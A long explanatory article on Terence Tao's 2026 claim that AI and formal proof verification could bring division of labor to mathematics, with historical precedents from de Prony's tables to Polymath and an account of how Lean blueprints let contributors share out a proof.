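# Terence Tao's argument that AI could bring division of labor to mathematics

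## What did Tao argue about division of labor in mathematics?

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in 2006. In March 2026 he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring division of labor to mathematics, in which different people or machines do different parts of the same work, as they have in industry for more than two centuries. In his view, mathematicians have so far had to be fairly good at every stage of research, from finding a question to explaining the answer. AI, together with software that checks proofs, would let them divide up those stages, provided that the checking keeps up with the ideas.

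### Proofs, language models and divided work

The textbook example of division of labor is the pin factory that Adam Smith described in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). One worker drew out the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and another sharpened the point. Smith estimated that ten people working this way made about 48,000 pins a day, while one person making whole pins alone might not have made twenty. He attributed the gain to practice at a single operation, time saved by not switching between jobs, and machines, which are easier to invent for a small operation than for a whole trade.

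Mathematicians produce proofs, which are arguments that show why a statement must hold in every case. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the example of adding two even numbers. Trying a few pairs suggests that the sum is always even, but only a proof settles it. If the numbers are 2a and 2b, where a and b are any whole numbers, their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even. Other mathematicians then build on the result, so an error in one proof can invalidate later work that depends on it.

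Mathematicians agree unusually closely on what counts as a correct proof. In principle, they can require an author to spell out an argument until each step follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of the subject. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that Edward Nelson claimed in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. This went against what most mathematicians believed, but they and Nelson reached agreement after someone pointed out a subtle flaw and he withdrew the claim. In practice nobody spells out every step. Most proofs are prose mixed with equations, and mistakes in the published literature are common.

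A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write proofs, code and prose on request. Its training pushes it toward output that resembles good human work, so its proofs can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes. Formal verification guards against such mistakes. A person or an AI system translates the proof into the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks whether every step follows from the axioms. Mathematicians call this translation formalization, and in March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that it takes five to ten times as long as writing the proof. By August that estimate was already becoming outdated. Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI had significantly sped up both finding and checking proofs in many cases.

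### The conversation of 4 March 2026

Tao made the argument in a public conversation at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM). He spoke with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and James Donovan, also of OpenAI, who led the discussion. OpenAI helped organize the day, and IPAM's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* lists Tao on the organizing committee.

Donovan remarked that biology papers have more and more authors, and that mathematics looks like an outlier. Chen then asked how AI would change the large community projects Tao had run. Tao replied that AI and such projects combine very well, because AI would finally provide a way to use division of labor. His answer lasted about two minutes, and nobody on stage questioned its historical claim.

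A year earlier, Tao and Chen had a discussion that introduced AI as a "universal translator" that would let researchers collaborate outside their own domains, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* (2026). Such a translator would loosen specialization by field, where a mathematician knows one area, such as number theory, and does every kind of task within it. In March 2026 Tao was instead describing specialization by task, where one person might mainly verify results while others find the problems and strategies.

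The two transcripts of the conversation differ in ways that matter for anyone quoting it. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) attributes several of Chen's and Tao's remarks to Donovan. *Terence Tao and Mark Chen* (2026), on the site CEOInterviews.AI, labels the speakers more reliably. Both attribute the answer on division of labor to Tao. When he describes being swamped by hundreds of machine-made strategies, he says "AI can't deal with that" in OpenAI's version and "you can't deal with that" in the other. The second wording makes more sense because the worry is about the people in the project. The ending is also more confident in OpenAI's version, where the new style of mathematics "is" extremely effective rather than "could be".

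### The six tasks

Tao listed six tasks that make up mathematical research: generating problems, generating strategies, selecting a strategy, executing it, verifying the result, and communicating it. He gave no examples of these tasks.

Suppose a team is exploring sums of consecutive whole numbers. Nine is 4 + 5 and fifteen is 7 + 8, but nobody can find such a sum for eight. *Generating a problem* means turning this into a question worth answering: which positive whole numbers are not the sum of two or more consecutive positive whole numbers? A short table gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests that the answer is the powers of two.

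The next task is *generating strategies*. The team could have a computer check the first million numbers, draw the sums as staircases of dots and rearrange them, or write the sum as a formula and factor it. *Selecting a strategy* takes judgment about which of these is likely to work. The computer search can make the pattern more believable but cannot prove it. The formula looks more promising, because twice the sum of k consecutive numbers starting at m equals k × (2m + k − 1), and one of those factors is always odd and the other even.

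*Executing* the strategy is the technical part. Both factors are greater than 1, so the sum must have an odd divisor greater than 1. A power of two has no such divisor, so it cannot be the sum. The team still has to show that every other number works. If n has an odd divisor d greater than 1, then 2n equals d × (2n/d), an odd number times an even one. If k is the smaller factor, then m is half of (larger factor − k + 1). This is always a positive whole number, so the sum exists.

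*Verifying* means going through this line by line and checking, for instance, that m is never a fraction, which holds because an odd and an even number differ by an odd number. It also means checking that the theorem is the one the team meant. If the question had allowed negative numbers, eight would be the sum of the integers from −7 to 8, and the theorem would be false. *Communicating* the result means writing it up so that a reader sees why odd divisors matter, and placing it in the literature. In this case, the team would learn that the theorem is old.

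In real projects, people return to earlier tasks. If execution fails, they look for another strategy, and a verifier's objection may change the problem. Tao named the tasks in passing and did not say where one ends and the next begins, so he left open how cleanly they can be separated.

### Why mathematicians learn to do all six

Tao said that mathematicians specialize by field, but within a field each of them still needs some idea of where good problems come from and which strategies are promising, enough technique to carry out a strategy, and the ability to verify and explain the results. Some are better at one task than another, so they gain from working together. But they don't have the separate jobs found in a laboratory science, which has technical staff and project managers.

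Tao did not explain why in the conversation, but he had given a reason two years earlier in *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Christoph Drösser's (2024) interview with him for Scientific American. He said that collaboration depends on trust, and that it is hard to work with strangers unless you check what they send you line by line, so five collaborators is usually about the maximum. Everyone in the group also has to know nearly all the mathematics involved. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, slides for a talk about a large collaboration that included Tao, blame high barriers to entry, the demand for complete rigor, and ways of working that do not scale. These obstacles reinforce each other. Because a single bad step can ruin a proof, nobody can safely take over a colleague's half-finished work without understanding it, which takes most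 of the labor that the handover was meant to save.

Tao argued that AI, other collaboration tools and formal verification change this by making it possible to run projects in which a participant specializes in just one of the six tasks. AI's role is to fill gaps. In the imagined project, the team might have a good question and a promising formula but nobody comfortable with the algebra, and could ask an LLM for the missing step instead of stalling until they recruited someone. Tao told the audience about already working a little like this, handing AI small supporting results, called lemmas, when the pen-and-paper calculation was not worth the bother. *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), a report for OpenAI, quotes Tao as saying at the same event that AI now "saves more time than it wastes". Tao had not yet found it useful for the deepest part of solving a problem.

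Tao argued that teams would still need people because AI performance is "very jagged". AI is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder to a person. Klowden and Tao mention systems that beat human experts on a complex problem but also make blunders such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. Tao acknowledged that the mix of human and machine work would change over time, and AI improved a great deal in the following months. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) wrote in October that anyone with access to the best models could get solutions to many open problems once thought difficult, often without special expertise. Tao still called AI performance "extremely jagged" and said it was weak at tasks that are subjective, that depend on the real world, or for which data is scarce.

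Jaggedness also leads to the condition, because if AI automates the generation of strategies and nothing speeds up verification, the team ends up with hundreds of possible strategies and no way to tell which are good. Later in the conversation, Tao added a rule of thumb that the amount of AI one can profitably use depends on how strict the checking is. The August essay describes a backlog of proofs that extends to later stages: AI-generated proofs accumulate faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, and papers faster than referees can review them.

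### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Put in order, with the unspoken parts filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Mathematical research consists of six tasks, and different people or machines can do them separately.
2. Dividing labor makes work more efficient, as it has in every industry.
3. Mathematics is the exception. Its practitioners specialize by field, and each has to be fairly good at all six tasks.
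4. AI, collaboration tools and formal verification now make it possible for a participant to specialize in one task, partly because AI can supply a skill that the team lacks.
5. AI is too uneven to do all six tasks alone, so projects still need people.
6. Generating more strategies helps only if verification keeps pace.

Conclusion: if verification keeps pace, teams whose members specialize by task can do mathematics in a new and far more effective way.

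Tao concluded that mathematicians can now specialize, not that many already do. A survey finding that few do would make his argument less interesting but would not refute it.

Two of the premises rest on unstated assumptions. Premise 2 assumes that efficiency means the same thing in mathematics as in a factory. A pin is useful to someone who doesn't know how it was made, but a proof may not be. Later in the same conversation, Tao worried that people lose something when a machine takes them straight to the answer.

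In premise 6, "verification" covers two different tasks, checking a finished proof and picking the good strategies out of a hundred proposals. A proof assistant can do only the first. Tao said a few minutes later that only a human expert can give an informed opinion on the proposed strategies. Better software for formal verification therefore does not by itself meet the condition as Tao stated it. It helps when trying a strategy takes little effort, because the team can then try all hundred and have the computer check any proofs that result.

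### What the press report added

The AI news site The Decoder brought the argument to a wider public in late May 2026 with *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. The article credited only "OpenAI" and did not give the date of the conversation, so readers could easily mistake a remark almost three months old for a new one. Its source was most likely the transcript on OpenAI's forum, because both quote Tao's rule of thumb with the word "proportionate", while the CEOInterviews.AI transcript has "proportional". Nicholson's write-up for OpenAI covers Tao's views on verification but not division of labor.

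The summary is mostly fair. It leaves choosing a strategy out of the list of tasks, reducing the list to five, and it combines Tao's answer on division of labor with the rule of thumb, which he gave more than eight minutes later in reply to a question on another topic. According to the summary, Tao's new style of mathematics also depends on automation advancing in several areas at once, but his condition was narrower and concerned verification.

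The report's last paragraph describes a vision of "industrial mathematics", in which machines process billions of pieces of data and people contribute "inspired guesses" based on only a few observations. This vision comes from Tao's 2024 interview with The Atlantic, not from the March conversation. The Decoder also covered that interview, in *Renowned mathematician Terence Tao envisions AI-powered "industrial-scale mathematics"*. In it, Tao said that AI is good at turning "billions of pieces of data into one good answer", and that humans can make good guesses from ten observations.

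These ideas are Tao's, but they belong to a different argument. In 2024, he used "industrial-scale mathematics" to mean crowdsourced work on a great many problems, which would be shallower than an expert's years of work on one problem and would complement it. He returned to the theme in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), predicting that mathematicians would solve thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically. This kind of mass production does not require division of labor among people, since one mathematician with enough computing power could attempt it alone.

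### Earlier versions of the argument

Tao had used the phrase "division of labor" by June 2024. In the Scientific American interview, he used it to describe a project to formalize his and his colleagues' recent proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. More than 20 participants broke the proof into small steps, and each proved one in Lean. Tao managed the project without checking the contributions line by line. Some participants could concentrate on the mathematical direction while others specialized in writing the code.

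This claim is more modest than the March 2026 one. The team already had a problem, a strategy and a finished proof on paper, so it divided only the work of formalizing and checking. AI played little part. At the time, Tao thought nine out of ten suggestions a model made about connections between fields would be rubbish, but he expected AI to become a useful "co-pilot" within three years.

In the interview, Tao also compared mathematicians to craftsmen who carve and paint one wooden doll at a time, and a future project to making a smartphone, which no one person could build from raw metal. Tao predicted that such projects would have managers who do not understand all the mathematics, specialists in subfields, people who train AI on particular kinds of problem, and people who make AI proofs readable. Two of these jobs, managing a project and training AI, are not among the six tasks on the March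 list. *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, criticizes the vocabulary, singling out Tao's use of "project manager" in an earlier paper, and objects to writing about automation as if it were inevitable.

The most careful version of the argument is in a footnote to Klowden and Tao's paper, from the same month as the onstage conversation. They write that one can "envision an increasing division of labor" in which a mathematician specializes in a few aspects of research. One person might use AI assistants to prove results under the direction of a senior member of the group, while another might read the latest human and AI output and propose new questions. All of them should stay broadly familiar with every stage of research. In the conversation, Tao spoke of specializing in "just one" task and did not mention this safeguard. The footnote's version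 requires mathematicians to learn more, but it fits better with premise 6, because someone who knows nothing about the other stages would struggle to notice mistakes in them.

Tao said on stage that every industry had become more efficient through division of labor "except mathematics", and that AI would "finally" change this. The footnote contains no claim about the past. Tao's remark is in tension with the 2024 interview, in which he had already found division of labor in a mathematical project and credited Lean for it.

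## Had mathematicians never divided their labor before?

Mathematicians had divided their labor several times before AI, though rarely in the way Tao meant. The Decoder reported that specialization "was never an option in math", which is a stronger claim than Tao made. In OpenAI's transcript, he allows for specialization by field and rules out only specialization by task.

Mathematicians have long specialized by field, and specialists in one field can struggle to follow another. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalled presenting a proof to experts from several areas at a workshop in 1980. He could explain some parts to the topologists, who study shapes, in two minutes, but the analysts, who study functions and limits, needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. Other parts were easier for the analysts than for the topologists. But topologists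 and analysts still do the same tasks, each in their own field.

A counterexample to Tao's premise therefore has to involve people who did different tasks on the same piece of mathematics. The historical cases fit this description to varying degrees. Some groups divided up a calculation, others divided up the cases of a proof, and a few divided up the research itself.

### Logarithms made like pins

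In 1793, the French government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of its land survey, for new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. Scientists and surveyors relied on such tables to turn multiplication into addition. France needed new trigonometric tables because its metric reform was replacing the 90 degrees of a right angle with a decimal division. The government also wanted the tables to be the greatest ever computed.

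De Prony realized he would not live long enough to finish the tables by the old methods. In an 1824 speech, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he said he then came across Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on the pin factory, and decided to make logarithms the same way.

De Prony divided the staff into three groups. Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight skilled calculators used the formulas to work out the top line of each hundred-line sheet. A third group, 70 or 80 people by his count, filled in the other 99 lines using only addition and subtraction. Each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day, and most knew nothing of the theory behind them.

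The method of differences made this possible. Charles Babbage explained it in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) with the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Someone who knows only the starting values can continue the table by adding. The next gap is 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. Logarithms need more columns of differences, and their differences are only approximately constant, so the skilled calculators had to supply fresh starting values at regular intervals. According to de Prony, at most 1% of the 2.3 million numbers came from formulas, and the rest came from the third group's sums. Two workshops did every calculation separately so that they could compare the results.

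De Prony's story is probably exaggerated. In *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011), Denis Roegel concluded from the payrolls that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 people doing the sums. A list from late 1795 has 18 computers and checkers, whereas de Prony claimed in 1832 that there had been 150 to 200. De Prony also said that his teaching at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea, but the school did not exist yet. The staff did finish the tables, around the middle of 1796, but the money ran out and nobody ever printed them in full.

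Roegel also points out that the project was not much like Smith's pin factory, where each worker had a different operation. Most of de Prony's staff did the same job on different rows, and the main division of labor was between the three groups.

Babbage saw an advantage in this that Smith had not listed. An employer who divides up a job can pay for exactly the skill that each part requires. Babbage calculated that pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much to make if the man who tinned them, at six shillings a day, did every step himself, even if he worked as fast as the others. In the same way, an accomplished mathematician's time was too valuable to spend on addition. Babbage called this the division of mental labour. He was already building a machine to replace the third group.

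In Tao's terms, the mathematicians at the top selected a strategy, and the other two groups executed it. The second group also checked the third group's work without having to repeat every sum. The project came closer to specialization by task than Tao's remark suggests, but it produced numbers rather than theorems. The mathematicians already knew the method would work, and nobody in the other two groups had to judge whether an idea was promising.

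The Mathematical Tables Project took the division of calculation further. It began in New York in 1938 as a job-creation scheme run by a federal agency, the Works Progress Administration, and employed about 450 people at its height. They were called computers, which was then a job title. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch planned the calculations and broke them down into worksheets. According to David Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005), Blanch's staff worked in groups according to the arithmetic they could do, with a large group that only added and others that handled subtraction, multiplication or long division. The project copied the pin factory more closely than de Prony's had, but the work it divided was again calculation. Electronic computers later took over nearly all such work.

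### A proof too long for one person

Proofs are harder to divide among people than calculations, but mathematicians have done it when a proof split naturally into cases. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers, and the classification lists them all. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which spans several hundred papers, mostly published between the 1950s and 2004.

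Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), wrote that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups took up 15,000 journal pages. They credited Daniel Gorenstein with developing the program and assigning parts of it to an informal team. His role sounds like that of the project manager Tao said mathematics lacked. But Saunders Mac Lane, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Michael Atiyah and others, 1994), called their account a complete misunderstanding. He thought the classification depended mainly on inspiration, including Richard Brauer's early ideas, a famous paper by Walter Feit and John Thompson, and the unexpected discovery of new groups.

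Both accounts can be true of different periods, since Gorenstein could hand out the remaining cases only after others had found methods for attacking them. The participants divided the theorem into cases, but whoever took on a case still did most of the six tasks for it, which included finding an approach, proving the result, checking it and writing it up.

Their difficulties came when they had to put the pieces together. Morris Hirsch, another contributor to the *Responses*, asked whether any expert claimed to have read and verified the whole proof. He had heard that people never finished some of their assigned parts. Mac Lane acknowledged that one small part was still unpublished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing case in 2004, in a proof of more than a thousand pages.

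### The proposal to separate conjecture from proof

Jaffe and Quinn were mainly interested in a different kind of division. In a section headed "Division of labor", they made much the same observation as Tao, 33 years earlier. They noted that until the beginning of the twentieth century, the same physicists proposed theories and tested them in the laboratory. Physicists then split into theorists and experimentalists. Mathematicians had not split, and those who speculated about a result were still normally expected to prove it.

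Jaffe and Quinn thought a split was nevertheless beginning. Physicists working on string theory, including Edward Witten, were producing striking conjectures about knots and other mathematical objects. The physicists had no experiments to test their ideas, so mathematicians tested them with proofs instead.

Jaffe and Quinn saw benefits in this but worried about who would do the proving. Mathematicians do not usually give credit twice for the same result. If someone receives full credit for a theorem after only sketching a proof, whoever completes the proof gets credit only for filling in the details. Few people want that job, so work in the area can stop, with everyone unsure which results they can rely on. Jaffe and Quinn gave several examples, including an Italian school of algebraic geometry that collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation.

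Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work clearly, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally put a warning in the title. A major share of the credit would go to whoever supplied the proof. Journals would publish an announcement of a result only after accepting the full paper. With these safeguards, they argued, mathematics could support specialists in speculation as physics does.

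The replies were mixed. James Glimm wrote in the *Responses* that applied mathematicians already labeled their standards of proof in broadly this way, and Hirsch found most of the rules sensible. Atiyah agreed that it was important to distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments but found the tone authoritarian. He also objected to the rule about credit, arguing that mathematicians were right to keep honoring W. V. D. Hodge for the idea behind a famous theorem, even though Hodge's proof was faulty and others had to correct it.

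The separation itself had the least support. Armand Borel categorically rejected dividing mathematics into a part with proofs and a part without. Mac Lane thought the existing custom was enough. Under that custom, people who had made advances in a subject were entitled to state conjectures, but the next step had to be proof, not more speculation. The historian Jeremy Gray worried that the new label would let good mathematicians publish an idea without trying as hard as they could to prove it. He argued that, at the highest level, hardly anyone is more likely to find the proof than the person who had the idea.

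Gray's point is the strongest objection to separating conjecture from proof. Babbage's savings depend on the parts of a job needing different skills, so that an employer can give the addition to someone who cannot choose the formula. If the people best at conjecturing are also the best at proving, separating the two tasks wastes their knowledge of the problem.

These replies are not a fair sample of what mathematicians thought. *How Are Programs Found?* (2016) notes that many came from people whom Jaffe and Quinn had criticized. Still, mathematicians did not go on to create a separate profession of conjecture-makers. They could already separate conjecture from proof when they needed to. André Weil, for example, stated a famous set of conjectures and outlined an approach that Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne later carried out. These tasks were divided between people over decades,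 but Weil did not specialize in speculation and had proved an important case himself.

### Thurston's reply

Jaffe and Quinn had used Thurston's work on three-dimensional shapes as a cautionary tale, saying that he never fully published the proof of a major theorem and that this discouraged others. Thurston replied that he had a complete proof, but that much of the background needed to follow it existed only in his head. He had spent years trying to pass that background on, partly through notes he mailed to about 1,200 people.

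Thurston's main objection was that Jaffe and Quinn's division of mathematicians into those who speculate and those who prove assumes that progress consists of theorems. He thought that mathematicians produce human understanding. Opponents of that assumption still use his argument. Benjamin Collas (2026) quotes it at the start of *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay on what machines can and cannot contribute.

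Thurston supported this with an experience from early in his career. He had quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and had written them up in a conventional style that was hard for outsiders to follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston believed that plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained. His account is limited evidence because it is one person's memory of why colleagues left, but it describes harm to the field that counting theorems would not reveal.

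Thurston compared mathematicians to a soccer team, in which only one or two players score but the others have not wasted their efforts. He wanted colleagues to recognize a much wider range of contributions than proving theorems, so that someone who mainly explains other people's ideas would do better than under the existing system. He rejected the particular division of labor that Jaffe and Quinn had proposed, but he left room for other divisions.

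### Polymath

In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an experiment that came much closer to Tao's idea. On his blog, he asked whether a large number of people could solve a problem together by posting small comments in public. He pointed out that some mathematicians like to throw out ideas, while others prefer to criticize them, work out the details, or explain them in a different language. He argued that a huge collaboration would let people specialize in the tasks they liked. His proposal did not involve AI.

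The first Polymath project looked for a new proof of a theorem about lines in high-dimensional versions of tic-tac-toe. Gowers and Michael Nielsen reported in *Nature* (2009) that 27 people, including Tao, posted about 800 substantive comments in 37 days. By then the group had the main ideas of a proof, which it published under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath. The participants loosely divided the work of generating strategies, criticizing them and carrying them out, but nobody had a fixed job, and a small number of experienced mathematicians did much of the work.

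Tao led a later project, Polymath8, which had a clearer division of labor. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. The participants lowered this bound to 4,680, and then to 246 using a new method from James Maynard. Zhang's argument had several parts that people could improve separately. Some participants studied how evenly the primes are distributed, others turned that information into a requirement for a pattern of numbers, and others wrote programs to find the narrowest pattern that met it. Each group could pass its result to the next as a few numbers, so a good programmer could contribute without mastering the hardest theory.

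Even so, Polymath8 started with a problem and a strategy from Zhang, and its participants mostly divided up the execution. In *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, Oliver López-Corona (2026) treats Polymath and the classification of finite simple groups as evidence that many people can produce and vouch for a proof by dividing the intellectual work. Both are good evidence that proofs don't need a single author, but much weaker evidence about whether people can build careers around one task, because the participants joined for a particular project and then returned to their ordinary research.

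### What the number of authors can reveal

These projects are unusual, so they are weak evidence of how most mathematicians work. Data on co-authorship partly support Donovan's remark that mathematics is an outlier. Mathematicians worked in smaller groups than other researchers in science and engineering, but their groups were also growing. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, reports author counts for millions of papers. Between 1955 and 2000, the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%, and the average number of authors rose from 1.22 to 1.84. In science and engineering as a whole, the average rose from 1.9 to 3.5.

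Equipment explains part of the gap. López-Corona observes that a mathematician can get a long way with language, notation and diagrams, while particle physics and genomics need instruments, large budgets and technicians. The people who run a particle detector often co-author the resulting papers, and mathematics has few similar jobs.

However, the number of authors does not show who did what. Two people who prove a theorem together at a blackboard count the same as a pair in which one finds the strategy and the other checks it. Mathematicians also usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of the names does not indicate their roles either.

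In *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis asked why mathematicians work together more than they used to. One theory is that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master only a smaller share of it and needs partners who know the rest. This is hard to test because knowledge usually grows gradually, while other things that affect research are changing too. But around 1990, as the Soviet Union collapsed, much of the work of Soviet mathematicians became available to outsiders in a short time. They had worked largely apart from the West and were far ahead in some subfields but not in others.

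The three economists compared subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong with subfields where they had contributed less. Teams grew in both, but more in the subfields with a strong Soviet tradition. Researchers there also cited more Soviet work and became more specialized, as the theory predicts.

The comparison is useful because a general change such as the spread of email should have affected both sets of subfields. It cannot fully isolate the effect of new knowledge, because many Soviet mathematicians also moved abroad, bringing new colleagues and more competition for jobs to the same subfields. The study also measured specialization only by field. It suggests that mathematicians team up because they know different things, but it offers no evidence that one conjectures while another verifies.

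### A more accurate premise

Tao's statement that every industry except mathematics has benefited from division of labor is therefore too broad. De Prony's staff divided up calculations in the 1790s, group theorists divided up the cases of an enormous proof, and Polymath's participants split some of the six tasks among themselves. Journals also rely on referees to verify results, though these are usually research mathematicians who do it on the side. In their paper, Klowden and Tao claim more carefully that earlier technologies mostly changed how researchers communicated results, not how they created them. Even this claim describes pure mathematics better than it describes table-making.

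One version of the premise holds up. Mathematicians have often divided their labor, but before AI and proof assistants they seldom made a lasting job of just one of the six tasks involved in proving new theorems. The successful projects suggest this was because half-finished proofs were hard to hand over. De Prony's staff and the programmers in Polymath8 could hand over numbers, which others could check without redoing all the work.

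## How does formal verification let people share out a proof?

With a proof assistant, mathematicians can hand over an unfinished proof almost as easily as de Prony's staff handed over numbers. They state each missing piece precisely, someone else proves it, and a computer checks the proof. The rest of the team can then use the result without reading the proof.

### Why ordinary collaborations stay small

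In a typical collaboration, as Bolan and colleagues describe it, fewer than ten people with a lot of shared background knowledge discuss a problem around a whiteboard. Different members find different pieces of the solution, and the group then merges the pieces, cross-checks them, revises the paper several times and submits it for peer review. Every author takes responsibility for the whole paper.

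Cross-checking becomes unmanageable in a large group. If every author checks every other author's part, five people have 20 checks to do and fifty people have 2,450. Colleagues who know each other can skip some of these checks, but strangers cannot, and they may not even use the same vocabulary. The Polymath projects relied on moderators to check contributions. According to *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026), this bottleneck persuaded Tao that large collaborations would need some kind of automatic checking.

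### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : ∃ c, 2*a + 2*b = 2*c :=
  ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line formally states that for any natural numbers a and b, there is a number c for which 2a + 2b = 2c. The second line is the proof. It sets c to a + b and uses `omega`, a small program for routine arithmetic, to show that the two sides are equal. If the author had written a + b + 1 by mistake, Lean would have reported an error.

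Programs like `omega`, called tactics, save people from writing out every logical step. Some are long and complicated, so they could contain bugs. Lean guards against this by having the tactic produce a fully detailed argument, which a much smaller program called the kernel then checks. The kernel is easier to get right because it only handles a very basic language. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, people can use it in later proofs.

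The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a professor, a student, a tactic or an LLM, so a team can accept a stranger's proof without first deciding whether the stranger is competent.

Lean also lets people work in parallel. An author who has stated a lemma but not proved it can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean accepts the lemma provisionally and records that its proof is missing, so someone else can already use it to prove the main theorem. Mathematicians do something similar on paper when they assume a result that a colleague is still working on. But if the colleague proves something slightly different, they have to reread everything that relied on the original version, whereas Lean finds the steps that no longer work.

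Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of thousands of definitions and theorems that people have already formalized. If Mathlib covers a project's subject well, contributors can start with the project's own lemmas. Otherwise, they first have to formalize the missing background material.

### Blueprints and tasks

Lean projects usually divide up the work with a blueprint, which breaks a proof into small linked statements that can each be formalized separately. The blueprint explains every statement in ordinary mathematical language and links it to the matching Lean code. The blueprint software also draws a graph of which statements depend on which, colored to show the progress of each one.

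For example, the blueprint for the theorem that a power of two is never a sum of consecutive positive whole numbers would include three statements. The first is that twice the sum of k consecutive numbers starting at m equals k × (2m + k − 1). The second is that one of those two factors is odd, and the third is that a power of two has no odd divisor greater than 1. The theorem depends on all three, but they don't depend on each other, so someone could formalize the third without knowing that it had anything to do with consecutive numbers.

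Writing a good blueprint takes skill. It has to spell out details that a journal article would leave to the reader, because the person who picks up a lemma may know nothing about the rest of the proof. Tao (2023) compares a blueprint to a programming language that humans, rather than computers, compile, in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, a discussion among people who had just finished a formalization. He thought many mathematicians could learn to write one with much less effort than it takes to learn Lean.

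Each statement in the blueprint can then become a task for someone to pick up. Bolan and colleagues used a system that software companies would recognize:

1. An organizer posts a task, often after a discussion in the project's chat forum.
2. A contributor claims it by leaving a comment. The system allows only one claim at a time, so two people don't waste effort on the same lemma.
3. The contributor writes the Lean code and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's shared code.
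4. A server compiles the whole project with the new code and runs further checks, and reviewers read the proposal.
5. If all is well, the organizers merge it into the shared code.

Contributors can give up a task at any point, which frees it for someone else. The automatic compilation in step 4 matters because a change that is correct in itself can still break other people's work. Rémy Degenne, one of the contributors in the discussion Tao started, pointed out that without it, someone could edit one file and unknowingly break ten others.

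### The Freiman–Ruzsa formalization

The 2023 formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, which Tao described as division of labor in his 2024 interview, tested much of this system. The theorem concerns sets of strings of 0s and 1s. To add two strings, you add each digit separately without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. If you add any two of the strings 000, 001, 010 and 011, or add one to itself, you get one of the same four strings. Mathematicians call such a set a subspace. Most sets produce many more sums than they have members.

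The theorem is that a set with few sums must be closely related to a subspace. In the version on the project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, if a set A has at most K times as many sums as members, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A.

Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted their proof on 9 November 2023. Four days later, Tao asked for volunteers to formalize it. According to Hartnett, Yaël Dillies, a PhD student, drew up a rough blueprint within a day. Tao broke the argument into lemmas of about five lines, compared with perhaps 20 in an ordinary paper. On 22 November he posted a list of 22 unproved lemmas for people to claim. By the end of the month he had so many volunteers that he was looking for tasks to give them, and someone finished one extra task 46 minutes after he suggested it. Lean accepted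 the complete proof on 5 December.

About thirty people took part, including computer scientists and people who simply enjoyed puzzles, according to Plus' *Proof assistants part 2*. Tao estimated that he wrote only about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating the others. The proof relied on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines formalizing basic facts about it. He thought none of those lines had anything to do with the main part of the paper.

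In a post during the project, Tao (2023) called this separation "decoupling". Contributors could prove a lemma without understanding the overall argument, and Lean experts could improve the code without knowing the field.

The project's speed is less of a guide to how an ordinary one would go. Johan Commelin, who also took part in the discussion with Tao, pointed out that the project attracted so much help because four famous mathematicians had just solved a well-known problem. The proof was also unusually easy to formalize, since it was fairly short and used mostly elementary methods. The volunteers found only a few very minor typos in the original paper.

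### The Equational Theories Project

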